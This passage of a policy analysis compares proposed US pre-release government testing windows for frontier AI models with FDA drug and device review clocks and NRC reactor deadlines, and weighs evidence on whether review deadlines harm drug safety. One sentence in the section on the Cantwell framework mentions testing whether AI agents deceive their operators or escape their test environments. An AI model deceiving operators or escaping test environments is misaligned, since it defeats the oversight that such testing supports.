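Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took this idea further in a framework published on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and third parties would test the models continuously, and independent audits would check compliance. The framework lists principles but has no legislative text.

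An aide said government experts might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, since this needs national security expertise. Outside groups, the aide said, might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. With narrower jobs, testers would have a better chance of finishing in a short window.

None of the fixed windows solves the problem of differences between early and final versions of a model, which AISI encountered with Mythos Preview. Neither the executive order nor S.5061 has a rule for a model that changes after the government gets access, whereas the FDA can extend its review after a major amendment. Continuous testing would cover each new version. But unless Congress also required a minimum period before release, a developer could launch a model on the first day of testing.

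Cantwell has also co-sponsored a more modest bill, S.3952, by Senator Todd Young of Indiana. It would write NIST's AI centre into law, making it harder for an administration to close, and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Developers would have no new duty to give the centre access to their models.

### The White House accord

The administration chose company commitments over a longer government window. On 29 September, the day of Cruz's objection, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles with strong internal controls and layers of internal and external review.

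The accord calls for outside auditors but not for government review before release. A developer could therefore comply with it and still give government testers only a few days with its next model, or none.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Status | What starts it | Length | Who tests or reviews | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June 2026 | Developer volunteers a covered model | Up to 30 days before release to partners | NSA and other agencies | None under this order |
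| S.5061 | Introduced | Planned entry into commerce | At least 21 days | NSA, with infrastructure operators and researchers | None; fines for late access |
| AI Safety Board bill | Blocked 29 September 2026 | Planned release | At least 45 days | New board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards |
| S.2938 | Sent to committee in September 2025 | Planned entry to the market | No fixed period; 90 days to set up the programme | Energy Department | Testing required before sale |
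| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | No text by 14 September 2026 | Not settled | None reported | Disputed | Power to block, with a court challenge |
| FRONTIER Act | Text dated 22 July 2026 | For emergency referral, an imminent catastrophic risk | Referral not tied to a release date | Outside verifiers | Emergency orders |
| Cantwell framework | Principles only | Model falls under NIST standards | Continuous | Government and third parties | Not settled |
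| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Company commitment | None | Companies themselves and outside auditors | None |

The table leaves out two of the five parts of a clock, fees charged to developers and rules for pausing or extending the window, because neither the order nor S.5061 includes them. Without a pause rule, a day spent waiting for the developer to fix a broken connection counts the same as a day of testing.

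The testing window would be about 15 business days under S.5061, 21 for the full window under the order, and 32 under the AI Safety Board bill. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. If setup and write-up take six business days, as in the earlier example, S.5061 would leave nine for tests and the AI Safety Board bill about 26. The AI Safety Board bill's 45-day window is a little over twice as long as S.5061's 21-day window but would allow almost three times as much testing.

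These comparisons assume that every window ends on the same day, which is often wrong. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the executive order, the government could have access from 30 January, 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. The AI Safety Board bill would require access by 15 February if "release" means release to the public, or by 15 January if it includes release to partners. Under S.5061, the corresponding dates would be 11 March and 8 February. If the AI Safety Board bill counts only public release, its 45-day window could give officials less time before the public launch than the order's 30-day window.

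S.5061 is ambiguous about which kind of release it covers. The section's heading refers to "public release", but the duty applies when a model enters commerce, which could include a sale to a few chosen customers. A law that counted back from public release would not have required any testing before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its security partners, even though the model could find and exploit serious flaws in other people's software.

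## How do the clocks for drugs, devices and reactors work?

Testing windows for AI are counted back from a release date that the developer chooses. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, count forward from a company's application. While the FDA waits for the company, it keeps the clock running in a drug review but stops it in a device review. The NRC used to work to non-binding schedules, but since May 2025 it has been under orders to adopt fixed deadlines.

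### Drugs: 180 days in law, 12 months in practice

Congress wrote a deadline into drug law in 1962, when it authorised the FDA to approve new drugs for both safety and efficacy. Within 180 days of an application's filing, the agency must either approve it or offer the applicant a hearing, unless the two agree on a longer period.

In practice, the FDA works to goals that it negotiates with drug companies every five years under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), which lets it charge them fees. *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets a goal of 10 months for standard reviews and six months for priority reviews. The priority goal is almost the same as the 180 days in the statute. The standard goal is four months longer, and the filing check brings the total to 12 months.

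The start date depends on the type of application. If the FDA has approved a drug's active ingredient before, or if a company wants to add a new use to a drug already on sale, the clock starts when the application arrives, so the 60-day filing check counts toward the review time. The FDA aims to review a change in how a drug is made within four months if the change needs approval first, and within six months if it doesn't. A company that resubmits a refused application with only small corrections can expect an answer in two months.

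### Inside the twelve months

Much of the work needed to start a drug clock happens before the application arrives. The FDA strongly encourages companies to meet its reviewers at least two months before they apply and agree on what a complete application will contain. A company may send a few minor pieces, such as updated data on the drug's shelf life, up to 30 days after it applies, but it must submit the full report of a main clinical trial with the application. If the agreed pieces do not arrive, the FDA refuses to file the application.

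A company can insist on filing anyway, "over protest" in the FDA's phrase, but few are likely to want to. The first review gets a goal date, but reviewers generally will not ask the company questions or read its amendments. If they turn the drug down, the next attempt has no goal date, and the FDA will review it when resources permit.

For an application that the FDA accepts in the normal way, the schedule runs roughly like this:

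1. By day 74 after receipt, the company gets a letter with the problems reviewers have noticed so far and the planned timeline.
2. Around the middle of the review, a project manager calls to describe any significant issues, including major safety concerns.
3. Reviewers aim to finish their main assessments before a late-cycle meeting with the company. For a standard application this generally takes place at least three months before the goal date, or two months for a priority one.
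4. If the FDA wants advice from an outside committee, the committee meets at least two months before a standard goal date, or six weeks before a priority one.

When there is no outside committee, reviewers of a standard application have about nine months from receipt to finish their assessments and another three to resolve what they found, so about a quarter of the review is reserved for that last step. In the earlier example of a 20-day AI testing window, the testers had three days to write up their findings and none to discuss them with the developer.

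The FDA can use its three-month extension for a major amendment only once in each review cycle and, except in rare cases, only when the new material could fix known faults and lead to approval in the same cycle. It may also add three months if it finds that the company failed to list a factory that needs inspection. It cannot extend a review merely because its reviewers are behind.

### One drug, from acceptance to approval

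Johnson & Johnson already sold Tecvayli, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, when it applied for approval to combine it with another drug, Darzalex Faspro. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity* reported that the FDA accepted the application on 15 December 2025. Because this was a new use for an approved drug, the review clock started the day the FDA received the application.

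The FDA decides whether to file an application within 60 days of receiving it, so this one probably arrived between 16 October and 15 December 2025. Priority review put its goal date between 16 April and 15 June 2026. Under standard review, the goal date would have been between 16 August and 15 October 2026.

The FDA approved the combination on 5 March 2026, 80 days after accepting the application and between six and 15 weeks before the priority goal date. Reviewers may finish well before a goal date, and here they had an extra reason to hurry because the FDA had given the drug a priority voucher on the day it accepted the application. The agency promises a decision in one to two months for drugs with these vouchers.

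### How often the FDA meets its drug goals

A refusal by the goal date counts as an on-time review. For applications received in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the FDA acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard applications for new drugs and biological products, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. It met all 10 of its review goals for that year's submissions, compared with eight for the year before.

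The result for standard applications could still change. When the FDA compiled the figures on 30 September 2025, four of the 33 applications it had filed were still pending and within their goal dates. If two of the four finished late, the rate would drop from 93% to 88% and the FDA would miss its goal.

The FDA can also meet its deadline without approving the drug. According to preliminary figures, it approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first review cycle. Roughly a third of standard applicants therefore had to wait for a second cycle or give up.

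New drugs make up a small part of the workload. Of the 3,691 actions behind the FDA's 2024 results, 3,207 concerned manufacturing changes to approved drugs. A single on-time rate for the whole programme would mostly reflect those changes, so the separate figures are more useful.

When the report closed, the FDA was meeting eight of its 10 review goals for the 2025 fiscal year. It had finished six of seven priority applications for products without a new active ingredient on time, and five of six resubmitted requests for new uses. These groups were so small that one late review in each was enough to miss the 90% target. The FDA did worse on its goals for meetings, written replies and notices, meeting 25 of 32 for 2024. It may be giving priority to its decision dates over the advice it gives along the way.

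These figures may also predate the worst of the FDA's staffing problems. The agency lost many employees in 2025 and had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). Most of the standard applications from the 2025 fiscal year were still under review when the report came out, so a slowdown would show up only in later reports. The FDA's proposed agreement with industry for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same review-time goals for new drug applications, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026).

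### Priority vouchers: a promise of one to two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced a much shorter review clock for a few products. A drug could qualify if it responded to a public health crisis, was an innovative breakthrough or met a large unmet need, or if its maker would produce it in the United States or offer it more cheaply. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives the target as one to two months, compared with six months or more for the agency's other priority programmes.

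The difference in work is smaller than that comparison suggests, because the new clock leaves out part of the review. In *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025), HHS promised a decision within one to two months after a company files a *complete* application. But the FDA asks companies to send manufacturing data and the proposed label at least 60 days before the last part of the file, according to its page *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. Reviewers could therefore have some of the evidence for three or four months, although the official review lasts only one or two.

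Near the end of a review, the team takes its recommendation to a council of senior officials. Under the FDA's internal guide, the council discusses approval one to two weeks before the target date, and the deputy chief medical officer receives the background papers as little as three days before the meeting. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group that opposed the programme, argued that three days was too little time for complex safety data and that one or two weeks was too short to resolve any problems the council found. Officially, the FDA centre responsible for the product still makes the decision.

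The dates of the first nine approvals that the FDA listed, up to July 2026, show how long companies waited after getting a voucher.

| Product | Use | Voucher announced | Approval announced | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 16 October 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 54 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 6 November 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 112 |
| Tecvayli combination | Multiple myeloma | 15 December 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 80 |
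| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | 6 November 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 133 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 6 November 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | 16 October 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 189 |
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | 5 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 3 |
| Casgevy, young children | Sickle cell disease | 6 November 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 237 |
| Lipfendra | High cholesterol | 19 December 2025 | 17 July 2026 | 210 |

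CSPI calculated an average of 102 days for the first seven. Adding Casgevy and Lipfendra raises it to 129 days, more than twice the two-month target. But the table counts from the voucher, while the target ran from the complete application. Companies had up to two years after getting a voucher to apply, so a long gap may only mean that the company applied late. Bizengri's three days understate its review time, since the FDA must have nearly finished that review before it awarded the voucher. CSPI asked the FDA to publish the time from filing to decision for every voucher drug, which would show how long the reviews took.

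In January 2026 Reuters reported, based on internal FDA documents, that the agency had pushed four drugs past their original target dates, out of at least seven whose reviews had begun. Reviewers had planned to decide on 21 November 2025 whether Sanofi could sell its diabetes drug Tzield to more patients, but held off for more than a month after reports of side effects, including a death that the FDA considered related to treatment. They took two more weeks for bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder, because of doubts about the trial data and the drug's potential for abuse. The other two delayed drugs were Hernexeos and Foundayo.

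The FDA had reserved the right to extend voucher reviews, so these delays did not break its rules. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that it was "a very good sign" that the FDA was willing to hold back. The delays probably show the programme working better than its promise of fast reviews would suggest, because a target of one to two months is dangerous mainly if reviewers feel they have to meet it.

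Some FDA staff apparently felt pressure. Newsday reported that staff working on an obesity pill heard they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. RAPS's *DIA* reported that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". CSPI cited news reports that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. Work on other companies' products was presumably delayed.

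The choice of drugs was also controversial. CSPI found that 10 of the 22 voucher drugs came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and it found no stated reason for 13 of the awards. At least nine of the 22 were already in another fast-track or special review programme, so the voucher shortened a review that was already short.

By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22, and several had reached the market at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. But it had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and sources told Reuters that it had shelved the programme (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). HHS disputes this and says the pilot is ongoing. Career scientists again control the timelines for the nine drugs still in the programme. The council did not vet two of the drugs approved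 after Makary left, Lipfendra and the pancreatic cancer treatment Rasonque.

### Devices: a clock that stops

The FDA reviews most new medical devices through a filing called a 510(k), which it uses to check whether the device is similar enough to one already on the market. A novel high-risk device needs premarket approval, which involves a much fuller review. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 3,238 authorised 510(k)s in 2025, 41 premarket approvals, and 2,210 supplements to premarket approvals, which cover changes to approved devices. Most approvals for high-risk devices are therefore for changes, as they are for drugs.

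The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 "FDA days", according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a guide to the device fee agreements by the consultancy Innolitics. For novel high-risk devices the goal is 180 days, according to RAPath's *MDUFA Performance Goals & Timelines*. FDA days count only the days when the file is with the agency. The count stops when reviewers ask the maker in writing for missing information, and resumes where it left off when the answer arrives.

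Suppose a company submits a new blood-pressure cuff on 1 March 2027. The FDA has 15 business days to check that the file is complete, and accepts it. On 30 April, day 60, the reviewers ask for more data on how accurate the cuff is for people with large arms. The company runs another study and replies on 9 July. The reviewers clear the cuff 25 days later, on 3 August. The FDA has met its 90-day goal because only 85 of the 155 days since submission count toward it.

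The FDA must send the maker a first substantive response within 60 days of receiving the file, and the reviewers in this example asked their question on the last day allowed. If they had asked on day 20, the whole review would probably have been shorter, but the FDA's own count of days would have been about the same. Because the clock pauses while the maker answers, reviewers have little reason to ask early, and a reviewer who is running late can even gain time by sending another question.

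To deal with this, the device industry and the FDA added a second measure in their third fee agreement, the "total time to decision", which counts both the FDA's days and the manufacturer's. Janet Trunzo, an executive at the industry group AdvaMed, explained this history in a statement and described the goals in the first agreement, from 2002, as too complex to keep (Trunzo, 2025). The FDA classes total time as a "shared outcome" because it depends on how quickly the manufacturer answers as well as how quickly reviewers read.

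The total-time goal for 510(k)s fell from 128 days in fiscal year 2023 to 112 by 2025, and the goal for novel high-risk devices fell from 290 to 285. These goals are averages, while the 90 FDA days are a limit that nearly every submission should meet, so subtracting 90 from 112 understates how long the clock can pause. If most 510(k)s finish within 90 FDA days, the average one can spend more than 22 days with its maker and still meet the total-time goal. For a high-risk device, the maker could take more than 100 of the 285 days.

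If the FDA has not decided on a 510(k) within 100 FDA days, it gives the maker written feedback explaining the delay, and the two sides meet to agree on next steps. New types of device that are not high-risk go through a separate route called "de novo", which has a goal of 150 days. The FDA granted 27 de novo requests in 2025.

The FDA's device centre met its 2025 review times for all types of approval, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2025*. If that includes total time, the average 510(k) took no more than about 112 days, against an advertised 90. The next fee agreement would raise the total-time goal for 510(k)s back up to 128 days in 2028, lower it to 112 again by 2032, and keep the 90-day goal unchanged.

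### Reactors: from schedules to deadlines

The reactor clock is the newest of the three. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make its licensing reviews more efficient and to set up an expedited process for new reactors (law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025), which told the NRC to replace its nonbinding "generic milestone schedules" with fixed deadlines, backed by caps on the fees it can collect.

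The order allows no more than 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and no more than one year for an application to keep running an existing one. The clock may pause only for a failure by the applicant, whereas under the device rule any request for missing information stops it. If NRC staff realise halfway through a review that they need an analysis nobody had asked for, the order seems to require them to fit it within the deadline.

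The order also has no equivalent of the FDA's 90% target. The FDA can miss the goal date on a few unusually difficult applications and still meet its target, but a single late review would put the NRC in breach. The 18 months apply to a reactor "of any type", so a novel design gets no more time than a familiar one.

The 18 months also run until the final decision, so they have to cover more than the staff's safety assessment. For some licences the NRC must hold a hearing even when nobody objects to the application. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the hearing procedure from 15 May 2026, citing both the ADVANCE Act and the order. This should help because the hearing comes late, when there is the least time to make up for delays.

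The order gave the NRC until 23 February 2026 to propose its new rules and until 23 November 2026 to publish final ones, by the reckoning of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a policy group. Some of the rules came out well before the second date:

- On 25 March the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, an optional licensing route with safety standards that apply to any kind of reactor. It took effect on 29 April.
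- Alongside it, the NRC proposed letting applicants rely on earlier government authorisation and testing of a design, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The Energy Department's own reactor programme is one source of such designs.
- The NRC's revised fees took effect on 17 August, as listed by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

Under the proposal on earlier testing, as with AISI and CAISI, the second body would depend on the quality of the first one's work.

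The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that an NRC official expected Part 53 to bring approval of reactor designs within 18 months and to cut the cost of an application by half or more. This is still a forecast, and hardly any reviews could have run late yet, because even an application that reached the NRC on the day Trump signed the order would have reached the 18-month limit only on 23 November 2026.

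By May 2026 the NRC had met the one-year clock at least once, finishing a review for the Robinson plant in less than 12 months, according to Power Magazine. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, called the executive order "the catalyst" for the agency's changes. The order may well deserve some credit, but Robinson is an existing plant, and the reviewers could draw on decades of operating records. A new design has no such records, so the Robinson review is little evidence of whether the NRC can judge one in 18 months.

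### Where the counting starts

The three clocks look quite different side by side.

| Clock | Counting starts | Length | What pauses or extends it | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with a new active ingredient | 60 days after receipt, if the FDA files the application | 10 months, or 6 for priority, for 90% of applications | 3 months more for a major amendment or an unlisted factory | 27 of 29 standard and 38 of 40 priority on time, fiscal year 2024 |
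| Drug with a priority voucher | Filing of a complete application | 1 to 2 months | Reviewers may extend | 4 of at least 7 reviews delayed by January 2026 |
| Device similar to one on sale | Receipt of a file that the FDA accepts | 90 FDA days for 95% of files | Stops while the maker answers | FDA reported meeting its 2025 review times |
| Novel high-risk device | Receipt of a file that the FDA accepts | 180 FDA days | Stops while the maker answers | FDA reported meeting its 2025 review times |
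| Reactor | "First required step" in the process | 18 months if new, 1 year for continued operation | Pauses only for a failure by the applicant | Robinson plant finished in under 12 months |

In all three systems, the regulator does not have to decide on an incomplete application. The FDA can refuse to file a drug application, and it can turn a device submission away within 15 business days. The company must then fix the file and submit it again, and the lost days do not count against the FDA. The NRC likewise checks whether an application is complete before it formally accepts it for detailed review, a step it calls docketing.

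The reactor clock is less certain than the other two because of the wording of Executive Order 14300, which starts the 18 months at the "first required step." If that step is docketing, reactors follow the same pattern as drugs and devices. If it is the application's arrival, the completeness check uses up part of the 18 months, and the NRC could recover that time only by treating a poor application as the applicant's failure. A company whose review ran late would have good reason to argue for the earlier date.

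Requiring a complete file before the clock starts gives companies a strong reason to prepare, since every gap delays the start. It also lets regulators promise a fixed review period. The FDA already has the trial reports, the factory list and the proposed label when it starts counting, and it has usually discussed them with the company months before.

The AI windows lack this step, so time lost to a broken connection or an early version of a model counts against the 30 days under Executive Order 14409. Under a drug or device clock, that time would pass before day one.

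## Do deadlines make reviews faster, and do they make them worse?

The FDA now reviews a new drug in well under half the time it took before the user fee act of 1992, and the deadlines that came with the act are one reason. It is much less certain whether the deadlines also let more dangerous drugs through. Researchers have argued about this since 2008, and much of the argument depends on a few dozen drugs.

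### How much faster

The median review time fell from 26.6 months between 1980 and the act to 10.0 months between 2012 and 2024, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time*. Review times also became much more predictable, as the range covering the middle half of them shrank from 23.6 months to 4.1.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, cites a similar fall, from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 in 2022, as a sign that reviews speed up as regulators and companies gain experience. But the act also gave the FDA deadlines and, through the fees, money for many more reviewers. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). Because the same law introduced the deadlines and the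 fees, the fall in review times cannot show which of them made reviews faster.

### Telling deadlines from staff

More reviewers should shorten every review, but a deadline should pull approvals towards a particular month. Carpenter and colleagues used this difference to study 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug not yet approved. Their model adjusts for the drug centre's staff size, the application year and the identity of the largest companies.

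Staffing did matter, with each extra employee associated with a rise of about 0.1% in the monthly chance of approval. That compounds to roughly 2.7 times the chance for 1,000 more employees, but the published figure is heavily rounded, so the true multiple could be between about 1.6 and 4.5.

Even after this adjustment, approvals jumped in the month of the goal. The table gives the estimated chance of approval in that month and nearby months, relative to the model's baseline of 1.

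| Review goal | Two months before | Goal month | Two months after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority drugs, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Standard drugs, 12 months (1993 to 1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard drugs, 10 months (from 1997) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

Drugs submitted before 1993 showed no such peaks. In 1997, the goal for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, and the peak moved with it. This is the best evidence that deadlines matter in their own right, because hiring could not have caused that shift. The newer peak is less sharp, though, and the drop just after month 10 was small enough to be due to chance.

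The second rise, three months after each goal, probably comes from extensions for major amendments, which move a priority drug's goal to month nine. If so, some approvals that look late also came at a deadline.

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs. The model does not show how much of the nearly 17-month fall in the median came from deadlines and how much from staff, and this would be hard to show with any model.

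### The 2008 study and its correction

The dispute over safety began in March 2008, when Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They applied a similar month-by-month model to records of new drugs from 1950 to 2005 and found that, after 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline.

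They then took the drugs that the FDA had reviewed under deadlines and compared the ones approved in those last two months with the rest. The drugs approved in those two months had more safety withdrawals and more new boxed warnings, which are the most serious warnings on a US drug label.

The FDA could not reproduce the study's numbers, which it said differed from the approval times in its own database, and sent the journal a letter disputing them. Janet Woodcock, the agency's director of drug evaluation, rejected the idea that deadlines affect safety, saying "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

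Carpenter corrected his figures in the journal that July and posted his raw data and a 151-page memo online. He admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records were also missing "a whole bunch". In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a boxed warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. When he extended the data through 2007, the rates were 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

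So the finding survived, but it rests on few drugs. The corrected percentages for 1993 to 2005 imply about 13 drugs with serious problems in the deadline group and 11 in the other. If four of those 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been about 11% and 7%. A few such errors are plausible, since the two sides disagreed about approval times.

Carpenter and the FDA also seem to have disagreed about what counts as a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the goal date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28% did. Resubmissions, which get their own goal dates, may explain part of the difference, because Carpenter counted from the first submission.

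### What the 2012 paper added

In 2012, Carpenter and new co-authors studied 337 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the number of drugs already available for it, priority status, the company's past approvals and the application year. Compared with the other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and about 1.7 times as many safety alerts.

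The 6.9 for withdrawals is the most striking of these numbers but also the least reliable, because withdrawals are rare. Its standard error is consistent with a range of about 1.5 to 32, while the range for boxed warnings is about 1.2 to 8.7. The paper also reports several other specifications, including two ways of matching deadline drugs to similar ones. None produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

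Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the label and may consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the report described a rush to finish labels. Reviews under deadlines were also less likely to include an advisory committee. In the deadline era, last-minute approvals seemed to have fewer committee reviews than others, but the difference was significant in only one of the two models.

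If this account is right, deadlines mostly lead to worse drug labels, which may omit a warning or recommend an unsafe dose. That would explain the later boxed warnings quite well, but it explains withdrawals less well, because a better label does not always make a dangerous drug safe enough to stay on the market.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also hurry when no formal deadline applies. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

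"Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems" identifies no country that formally judges its drug regulator on year-end output, and the FDA reports its approvals by a fiscal year that ends in September. The paper concludes that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the end of the year.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease, in both the United States and the European Union. With all the controls included, the American result meets only a loose standard of statistical significance, while the European result has stronger statistical support. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, but in the American data the effect remained after adjustment for market size.

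When December's share of a year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved that month drew about 10% more adverse-event reports in the United States. This is consistent with rushed reviews, though the mix of drugs approved in busy Decembers might also have been different.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that laxer drug reviews in December lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 extra deaths a year. The low figure starts from 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports of suspected harm for a typical drug. A 20% rise gives some 18,500 extra reports, and about 7.6% of reports involve a death. This is very rough, because a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Cohen and colleagues also say that if regulators are too cautious for most of the year, a laxer December could leave patients better off.

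### Studies that find little or no harm

Several studies have found no safety cost, but most of them tested something other than approval at the deadline.

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 user-fee act. Clark Nardinelli, a coauthor and FDA economist, later wrote a letter to the journal disputing Carpenter's data. A later study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, covered drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. FDAnews reported that the chance of a boxed warning or safety withdrawal was 21.2% before the act and 26.7% after it.

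Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of deadlines. Methods for detecting side effects improved over the same years, so the FDA could have issued more warnings even if the drugs were no more dangerous.

Other studies compared fast reviews with slow ones. *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no association between review time and serious adverse events after adjusting for other factors. But Mary Olson of Tulane University found that faster reviews were associated with more serious reactions, including hospitalisation and death, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, from the US government health research agency AHRQ. Olson also said that this risk has to be weighed against a drug's benefits.

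Grabowski and Wang also found that drugs with a shorter delay before their American launch had more serious adverse events. This suggests that speed could matter in a different way, because a drug that reaches the United States early has less of a track record in other countries, and a careful FDA review cannot supply one.

A fast review can be very different from a last-minute approval. An excellent application might be approved in month four, while a troubled one might take the full ten months and leave reviewers rushing at the end. A study summarised on a BMJ blog followed about 220 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and found at least one new safety problem in 71 of them. The 52 drugs approved within 60 days of their deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of those with longer reviews.

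The most direct challenge to Carpenter is a study by FDA officials of more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997 and launched before 2010 (Mezher 2017, *FDA Officials*). Eleven of the drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 got new boxed warnings. How close approval came to the goal date predicted neither outcome. Drugs given priority review were 3.5 times as likely to get a boxed warning, but they treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk.

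This study leaves out the first five years of deadlines, when bunching may have done most of its damage, before the FDA had learned to work to deadlines. The sample may also be too small to show a moderate effect, and FDA staff were judging their own agency. Even so, Carpenter's result would look more secure if they had found the same thing.

Patients can also gain from speed. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues found that earlier access to drugs had saved more than twice as many years of life as were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety, even using an upper estimate of the losses. That estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a warning added later, so it probably isn't a true upper limit. But the gains are large enough that a modest rise in safety problems would not show that the deadlines were a mistake.

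### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly studied programmes that speed up drug development rather than review deadlines. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later had some FDA safety action. Most of these actions were new warnings. Six drugs got boxed warnings and two left the market for safety reasons. Accelerated approval lets a company apply with less evidence, so these drugs would carry more unknowns even if reviewers had unlimited time.

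AJMC, a trade publication, reported on another study in which drugs with fast-track or breakthrough status had their first safety action sooner than other drugs. The researchers said their design could not show cause. Closer attention from doctors or the FDA could produce the same pattern.

The FDA's layoffs could eventually help separate the effects of deadlines from those of staffing, since deadlines and extra staff arrived together in 1992. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the agency cut about 3,500 posts, more than one in six, in April 2025. The drug review goals stayed the same, and RAPS reported that the drug centre still met them 96% of the time in 2025. If the remaining reviewers managed this by hurrying, safety problems should become more common among the drugs approved after the cuts.

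It is too early to check this for drugs approved in 2025. In the study of about 220 drugs, the median time from approval to a first safety problem was 4.2 years, so many of the problems with the 2025 drugs would appear in 2029 or later.

### Were the last-minute drugs just harder?

Reviewers may approve simple drugs early and need the full period for difficult ones. Drugs approved at the deadline would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Adjusting for disease and priority status helps, but Carpenter's data would not include everything that worried the reviewers, such as an odd liver result in one trial.

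If difficulty is the cause, risk should keep rising as reviews get longer and be highest for drugs approved after the deadline. If haste is the cause, risk should peak at the deadline and be lower on both sides. Carpenter's main comparison cannot distinguish these patterns because it puts early and late approvals in the same group. Splitting that group in two would be an easy test to run with existing data.

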